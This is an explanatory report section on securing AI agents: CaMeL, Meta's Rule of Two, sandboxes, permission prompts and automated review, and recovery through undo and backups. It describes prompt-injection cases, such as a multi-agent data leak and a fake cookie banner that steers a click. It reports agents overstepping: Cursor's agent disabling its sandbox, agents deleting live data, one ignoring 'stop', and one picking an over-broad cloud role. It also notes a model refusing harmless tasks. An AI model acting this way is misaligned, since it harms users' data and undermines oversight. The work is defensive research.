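Filters work by detecting attacks, and an attacker can revise the text until the filter misses it, as Nasr and colleagues showed for most of the defences they tested. Some harmful text also looks legitimate. A coding agent is supposed to follow a project's instruction file, so a filter that removed every instruction would make such files useless. Forged data, such as a false record of a code review, may contain no instructions.

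Adding more defences doesn't always help. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the higher-priority instruction made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with few drawbacks. On the trained model, most such additions helped little and had greater drawbacks, and some made it less robust. A second model that monitored replies helped more against people who adapted their attacks, lowering their success rate from 11.7% of tasks to 7.1%.

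Filters that look for text planted by an attacker don't stop runaway automation, which needs no attacker. For example, there was no planted text when Claude Code's script followed folder links into live files.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Even after training and filtering, the same model still reads text from strangers and chooses the agent's actions. Willison (2023) proposed splitting this work between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", develops this idea into a working system. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

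*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. Suppose a user writes, "Send the report to the address in this email."

1. Plan. A privileged model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
email   = get_email()
address = quarantined_model("find the address", email)
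report  = get_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

2. Run. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out these lines. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. Extract. A quarantined model reads the email. It has no tools, and all it can do is return a value for `address`.
4. Label. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. It labels the address as coming from an untrusted email, and the report with its permitted readers.
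5. Check. Before the report goes out, the interpreter applies security rules to the action, its inputs and their labels. The rules allow or deny the action. TechSpot adds that the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm.

If the email contains a planted instruction to forward the user's invoices, the agent won't forward them, because the program has no line for that and the quarantined model can't add one. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that the user's request determines which actions are possible and in what order, however persuasive the planted text is.

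An attacker who can write in the email can still put their own address there, and the program will send them the report as planned. Only the rules in step 5 can prevent this. A rule that limits the report to its permitted readers would stop the theft, but it would also stop delivery to a new client not on the list. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules forbids messages to any untrusted recipient, which would block the user's request entirely because the address comes from an untrusted source. The practical solution is to show the user the address and ask whether to send the report, so some of the protection depends on the user's attention.

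### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that, in the original tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL resisted attacks much better than marking untrusted text or repeating the user's task did. In their own study, they tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others.

Such systems can undo the separation. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent fetched data on job applicants from a database and asked a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the data. Both agents ran CaMeL, but the second trusted the summary because it arrived as part of its user's request. That agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers' version, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately.

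The table compares agents without CaMeL to agents with multi-CaMeL on an adapted version of AgentDojo. Each attack rate comes from 949 cases and each completion rate from 97 harmless tasks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: without → with | Tasks completed: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% | 69.1% → 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.0% | 76.3% → 26.8% |
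| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.0% | 78.4% → 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0.0% | 27.8% → 7.2% |

With CaMeL, GPT-5.5 completed about a fifth fewer of the tasks and gained no measurable protection, because none of these attacks worked on it even without CaMeL. CaMeL may still be worth using with such a model because its protection doesn't depend on having seen an attack before. That protection does rely on the interpreter, though, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can fail to track some indirect effects of untrusted data. Fable 5's completion rates are low partly because it refused more than half of the harmless tasks. It had perhaps recognised a well-known security test.

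Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can fetch the second file only if its plan already allowed for that.

This rigidity should limit one kind of runaway automation. If an agent's plan has no step for finding credentials, the agent can't start looking for them when a login fails. But CaMeL doesn't correct a bad plan, and it may hide a mistake about scope. In tests on industrial maintenance tasks, some agents couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period. The coordinating agent sometimes continued with the wrong data because its program was already fixed.

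A written plan does allow a check before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a map of every path it could take and test it against rules that cover the whole sequence. One example is for a security team that must not cut a computer off from the network without approval:

Always(isolated(*computer*) ⇒ approved(*computer*, isolation))

If some path breaks the rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and tries again. A similar rule could require a backup before every deletion, which would also help against runaway automation. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

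### Planning without seeing the screen

CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that works by screenshot. An email tool always sends email, but a click might log in, delete a file or open an advert, depending on what is on the screen. The planning model can't tell which, because it isn't allowed to see the screen.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes a program with a branch for each situation it can foresee. As the program runs, a quarantined model reports what is on the screen. Another isolated call answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter selects the matching branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL plans on AgentDojo.

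The researchers tested the design on the OSWorld benchmark. UI-TARS, a small open model, completed 60 of 339 automatically scored tasks without isolation. With isolation, and a larger model writing the plans, it completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance fell much more. Of 109 tasks it had completed without isolation, the isolated version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five.

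The paper's claim that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance relies on those five attempts. A user who runs a task once would keep 28%, and a user who runs it five times needs a way to tell which attempt worked. The design used nearly twice as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

It also leaves a weakness that the researchers call branch steering. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can put something misleading on the screen so that the agent takes the wrong branch. In one test, an advert imitated a cookie banner. The plan included a step for dismissing such banners, and the agent's click took it to a site the attacker controlled. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model, but versions of their attacks got past both.

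The rules in step 5 of the email example would help little here, because applying them requires knowing what an action does. A rule can forbid sending a report to an untrusted address, but the effect of a click can't be determined from its coordinates alone.

These designs deliberately give up some generality. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers whose patterns for agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". This restriction may suit a company that wants an agent to process invoices, but it's a poor fit for a user who wants one assistant for everything.

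### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers can also limit injection by restricting which abilities an agent combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses three of them:

- **A.** The agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B.** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three in one session. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three for a task should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

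Meta's rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third ability covers changing things as well as sending data out. An agent that reads strangers' email and can access and delete private documents breaks the rule even if it can't send anything.

Meta's own example shows how much the rule limits an agent. An email assistant reads new messages from anyone, searches the user's old mail and sends replies, which requires all three abilities. Without one of them, it can either summarise mail without answering it or answer only people the user already trusts. Evoke Security (2025) objects that requiring human involvement "shifts the burden to the user", an approach the company considers a proven failure.

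A second objection is that two abilities can be enough to cause harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every combination of two as "Safe". An agent with A and C but no access to private data could still follow a planted instruction to post abuse on a public forum or wreck a shared document. The "Safe" label is harder to defend than the rule's stated aim of avoiding the most serious consequences of injection.

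The rule applies only within a single session, which is also a weakness. An agent could read a malicious page in one session, save a note about it and act on the note in a later session that has access to private data. Each session would follow the rule if the developer counted the agent's memory as trusted.

The rule does not protect against runaway automation. An agent with B and C that never reads a stranger's text complies with the rule but can still delete a live database by mistake.

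### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox enforces restrictions on an agent from outside the model. The operating system blocks access to a restricted file whether an attacker, a vague request or a false belief led the agent to it, so a sandbox limits both prompt injection and runaway automation.

The strength of a limit on an agent depends on what it blocks. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests that IBM's security researchers ran on commercial agents in 2025. The first agent fixed bugs that people reported on GitHub. It worked inside a container, a common way to package and separate software, and could run only commands on an approved list, which left out those its developers considered dangerous.

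The testers found that some approved commands could start other programs, so someone with permission only to post a bug report could run their own code. From inside the container, they could connect to an outside server and could also reach copies of other customers' code.

The second product let users build their own agents. Its container allowed unrestricted outgoing connections and held security certificates and details of internal services. It also kept data between uses, so one customer might have found another's files.

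Both products had a container, but neither container isolated the agent well. Eykholt and colleagues recommend running the agent under an account with few rights, allowing connections only to approved addresses, and keeping leftover data and secrets out of its environment. They consider lists of permitted commands too weak for a system that can write its own code. Anthropic similarly concedes that any list of the permissions that effectively allow arbitrary code to run "will inevitably be incomplete".

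Blocking outgoing connections is especially useful against data theft, because an agent that follows a planted instruction then has nowhere to send the data. But a coding agent usually needs some network access, for example to download packages or reach GitHub. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent tried to post a script on a GitHub page to share it for debugging, with no attacker involved. A network rule that allowed GitHub for ordinary work could have let the post through.

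Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. That gives users a reason to loosen the sandbox or turn it off. An agent may also ship with little isolation. When Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw in February 2026, it could run tools in containers, but by default its main session ran outside any sandbox, with the same access rights as the user.

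The agent must not be able to change its own limits. Cursor's agent turned off its sandbox after a blocked command, and OpenClaw's agent could reach its own code and settings. Eykholt and colleagues warn that an injection could in theory use that access to disable OpenClaw's protections. An overeager agent that treats a restriction as a fault to fix could do the same without an attacker.

### Accounts, credentials and websites

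Running an agent in its own account on the computer gives it a separate set of permissions. The user can share one folder with that account and keep everything else private. Logs can also record the agent's actions separately from the user's. This setup is less convenient because the agent starts without the user's files, settings and logins, and the user has to grant each one it needs.

A login or token can undo this separation if it gives the agent access to more than the task requires. Least privilege means limiting both what a token can reach, such as one test database, and what it can do there, such as reading but not deleting.

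Giving tokens a short lifetime makes an agent less likely to find one that still works. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent used a token it found in an unrelated file, and a short-lived token would probably have expired before the agent found it. Once the agent had a working token, even a one-hour limit would have made no difference, because the deletion took nine seconds.

For a browser agent, the equivalent is a limit on which sites it may open and which accounts are signed in. Foerster and colleagues mention CeLLMate, a research system that applies rules to the requests a browser sends to websites. They think this approach suits browser agents well but is hard to extend to agents that also use desktop programs, because those programs have no comparable point at which to check an action.

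A list of approved sites reduces the number of strangers whose text the agent reads, but an approved shop or forum still publishes reviews and comments that could contain injected instructions. Signing the browser out of accounts is often more effective. Zenity's test message couldn't have reached every WhatsApp contact from a browser profile that wasn't signed in to WhatsApp. An agent in a signed-out profile can still compare hotels, but it can't book one with the user's account.

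### What containment can and cannot save

The table lists one restriction for each of six documented cases. The effects shown are inferences from how each loss occurred, since nobody has rerun the cases with these limits.

| Case | Failure | Restriction | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank-statement test on OpenClaw | Prompt injection | Email only to approved addresses | Statement stays private; a planted instruction could still delete the folder |
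| WhatsApp test on ChatGPT Atlas | Prompt injection | Browser with no signed-in accounts | No messages sent |
| Claude Code and folder links | Runaway automation | Write access to the test copy only | Live files survive |
| PocketOS | Runaway automation | Tokens that work only in the test environment | Live database survives |
| Summer Yue's inbox | Runaway automation | Permission to read mail but not move or delete it | Emails stay; the agent can only suggest changes |
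| William Baude's lecture notes | Runaway automation | Write access to the old notes only | Syllabus survives; the old notes remain at risk |

In the folder-links case, the operating system would have checked permissions on the real files, so the script's failure to recognise the links wouldn't have mattered.

The last row shows a limit that no sandbox can remove. A sandbox can restrict what an agent is able to change, but it must still let the agent change whatever its task requires, and an error from any cause can damage that material. With the best possible sandbox, the worst loss is therefore the value of that material. That may be almost nothing for an agent that writes a new summary, but it's the whole manuscript for one that edits a book.

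Narrower permissions can reduce the risk to *T* without removing it. An agent that tidies a downloads folder has to move files, but it may not need to delete any. Without permission to delete, it couldn't erase old installers or empty the bin, but it could still move a colleague's files out of a synchronised team folder.

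## Approval, automated review and recovery

A sandbox must let an agent change whatever its task requires, so anything the agent can change needs other protection. A person or a second program can check each action before it runs, and the user can prepare to undo any bad ones that get through.

### What a permission prompt can catch

A permission prompt pauses the agent until the user approves or rejects one action. It protects against planted instructions, overeager steps and mistakes about scope, as long as the user can recognise the problem from what the prompt displays. For example, if the prompt lists twelve branches the agent is about to delete, a user who spots a colleague's name can refuse.

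Many approval prompts show only a command, which may reveal little about its effect. In the folder-links case, a prompt would have described a script for removing an old test copy, as the developer wanted, without mentioning that some folders led to live files. A prompt can also mislead. When Choi and colleagues attacked coding agents, the agents justified their requests with forged information.

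Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that approval prompts make an action's consequences clearer, including whether the user could reverse it. They also want to let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action, because an agent that can't run one command may look for another with the same effect.

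### Approval fatigue

Most approval prompts concern harmless actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures for Codex use inside OpenAI, where 720 of every 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. An automated reviewer refused seven of the 720. If its decisions were about right, a user who approved everything without reading it would have been correct 99% of the time, and so would have had little reason to read the requests.

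Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the company put the figure at 97%, although users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Nearly all of the approved actions may have been fine, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The figure for plans suggests that people object more readily when they can see everything an agent plans to do. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they noticed a danger.

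People's own accounts are better evidence of fatigue. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about approval prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Many try to save their attention for riskier requests, and 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

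Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its approval prompts carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. The share was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who hadn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts, though the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

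Frequent approval prompts also lead people to switch them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command that began with "python", which lets an agent run almost any code it writes.

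### The 1,053-tester study

To compare people with its automated review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked in a test environment and knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

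The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated review, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Review blocked it | Review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
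| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These figures give little reason to expect a person to catch what the program misses. People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the review, about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked, about 15%. The commands that the program missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding the testers to the review would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

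The share of dangerous commands that people refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated review's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, although the people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product that won, and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have checked commands less closely than a developer whose own files were at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful.

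Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the 1,053 prompts contained. If there were only a few, the 89% depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked. The comparison also leaves out false alarms on the harmless prompts in the same sessions, so a program that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Even so, these problems can't easily explain such a wide gap. If people were three times as alert in their own work, they would catch about 41% of such commands, less than half the share that the review caught. The result applies to typical users, though. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

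### Fewer prompts and standing rules

An independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), compared three ways of giving an assistant permission to act. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned task, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. With all three methods, the prompts described each action in everyday words and included the data, recipient or amount involved.

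People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of those that went too far. In a second group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the user, including all seven that went too far. That group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and blocked 53.9%. Fewer prompts alone didn't make people more careful, though 18 is probably too few to tire anyone.

A third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group blocked only 39.6% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the prompt appeared, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. Yan added some people to this group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

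The 59.6% isn't directly comparable with the 13.6% from Anthropic's study. A dangerous command hidden among dozens of routine ones is harder to notice than seven questionable actions out of 18, and some of Yan's questionable actions were mild. Among people who approved every action individually, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many may have been glad of the call, and a user who knowingly approves an action has authorised it. It is more troubling that 35% of the same group approved the permanent deletion of the timesheet.

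### What automated review catches

In automated review, a second model or program decides in the user's place whether to approve an action, based on whether it could do serious harm and whether the user asked for it. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature in Codex, describes it as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no additional access. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

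In one case at Anthropic, an employee wanted read-only access to billing records, and the agent selected a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The automated reviewer detected the mismatch. A tired person might well have approved the role, because the approval prompt was about billing access, as the employee's request had been.

The best test of whether the reviewer catches overeager actions is also the smallest, with only 52 cases. In March 2026 Anthropic ran the reviewer on 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it later, so the test doesn't include overreach that nobody noticed. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

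In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode let through 81% of the actions that overstepped, compared with Anthropic's figure of 17%. The researchers attribute the difference to their deliberately ambiguous tasks, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. The two results are consistent, because a reviewer can recognise a plainly dangerous command more easily than it can work out what a vague request permits.

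OpenAI released its own version, Auto-review mode, in April 2026. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex stops to ask a person for approval about 200 times less often in this mode than under manual approval. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, but users approve almost everything, so that figure is better evidence of convenience than of good judgement. OpenAI's testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect systems of this kind to offer guarantees.

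Automated review has since reached many people who did not choose it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while sessions launched by other programs still started in manual mode.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The published tests cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about an assistant that edits shared documents or answers email, where a harmful action may look like an ordinary sentence. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

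### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

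Neither figure is the risk in an ordinary session. Let *f* be the share of all sessions that the safety systems flag and *h* the share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm. The share of all sessions with harm that this method can find is

*f* × *h*

Anthropic published *h*, the share of flagged sessions that involved harm, for each mode, but not *f*, the share of sessions flagged. If the systems flagged both modes equally often, the overall rate of harm would be 2.6 times as high with manual approval as in auto mode. If they flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have the higher overall rate despite its lower *h* of 2.4%, because the threefold difference in flagging would outweigh the 2.6-fold difference in *h*. Neither overall rate includes harm in sessions that the systems never flagged.

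The comparison isn't randomised either, because users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may keep manual approval on because the job is risky, as Anthropic advises. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if the approval prompts worked well. Auto mode might also attract experienced users who write clearer requests. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested, but different kinds of work could also produce that pattern. The tester study is better evidence that automated review catches more, because people and the program checked the same commands.

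### Undo and version control

Some harmful actions will get past any reviewer, so the user also needs a way to recover. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for fully restoring what an agent changed. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The user must have the authority to put it back without another person's help. Outsiders must not have seen the changed state or acted on it.

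Version control, such as Git, meets the first condition for files the user has saved in it. It can reverse a bad edit or deletion, but it can't recover work that nobody saved to its history. If the only copy of that history is on the same disk, the agent can delete it along with the files, as happened in the folder-links case.

Some coding agents have a built-in undo feature. Amazon's Kiro saves snapshots in a separate Git repository. Claude Code backs up files before changing them with its editing tools, but Anthropic warns that its undo feature doesn't track changes made by shell commands, restore deleted folders or cover files on other machines. The feature would not have restored the 48,218 live files, because a script deleted them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but whether it can reverse an effect outside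 that context depends on the action.

Restoring an old version of a file can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then simulated a colleague's later change to a different paragraph. Restoring the whole earlier file erased the colleague's change in all four variants of the test. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. These were small, controlled tests on made-up files, but shared documents present the same problem.

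An unsaved draft may have no earlier version to restore. In the same study, reopening a closed tab restored text from a plain form field in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

### Backups and delayed deletion

A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't change it. The agent's account and any credentials the agent might find should not have permission to delete or overwrite backups. PocketOS got its data back from copies that Railway kept off-site.

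After a failure, the user loses the work done since the last backup. If the system makes a complete copy every *t* hours and the failure comes at a random moment, the average loss is *t*/2 hours of work and the largest is *t*. With daily backups, the average loss is 12 hours. The user should also try restoring from the backup before an emergency to check that it works.

Delayed deletion keeps a deleted item for a set period before erasing it. It suits runaway automation well, because the user often notices the loss within hours. But it only works if the delay applies to every way of deleting the item. Railway's delay applied to deletions made through its website but not through the route that PocketOS's agent used. A recycle bin can't help when an agent overwrites files, as Gemini CLI did, because the computer doesn't treat overwriting as deletion.

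### A stop control that works

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working. Typing "stop" in the chat is unreliable because the model has to interpret the message like any other text. Summer Yue's agent kept removing her emails after she told it to stop. A dependable control blocks further actions in the program that carries out the agent's tool calls, whatever the model decides. It must also end commands that are already running. In a serious case, the user may also need to cancel the agent's credentials.

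A stop control can't restore anything, so its value depends on how quickly someone uses it. Stopping the script in the folder-links case after ten of its 103 seconds would have prevented about 90% of the deletions. Nobody could have stopped the PocketOS deletion partway through, because the agent needed only one request.

| Safeguard | What it can reverse | What it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Bad edits and deletions in saved versions of files | Unsaved work; any loss, if the agent deletes the only history |
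| A coding agent's own undo | Changes made with its editing tools | Changes made by shell commands |
| Backup the agent can't reach | Deleted, overwritten or corrupted data | Work done since the last copy |
| Delayed deletion | Deletions noticed before the period ends | Overwritten files; deletions by a route without the delay |
| Stop control | Nothing, but it prevents further losses | Anything the agent has already done |

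### Why a leak is permanent

None of these safeguards reverses exfiltration. A backup doesn't help because the owner of a stolen file still has the original, and deleting a sent message doesn't erase the recipient's copy or memory of it. This is Waghmare and Sufi's third condition. The victim can sometimes limit further harm, for example by changing a stolen password, but some stolen information, such as a medical history, can't be changed.

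*Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for safer agents, takes a snapshot before each destructive action but requires a person's approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world. Anthropic relies more on its reviewer, which it designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The rule fails when the reviewer doesn't recognise a leak, and in the March evaluation the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts.
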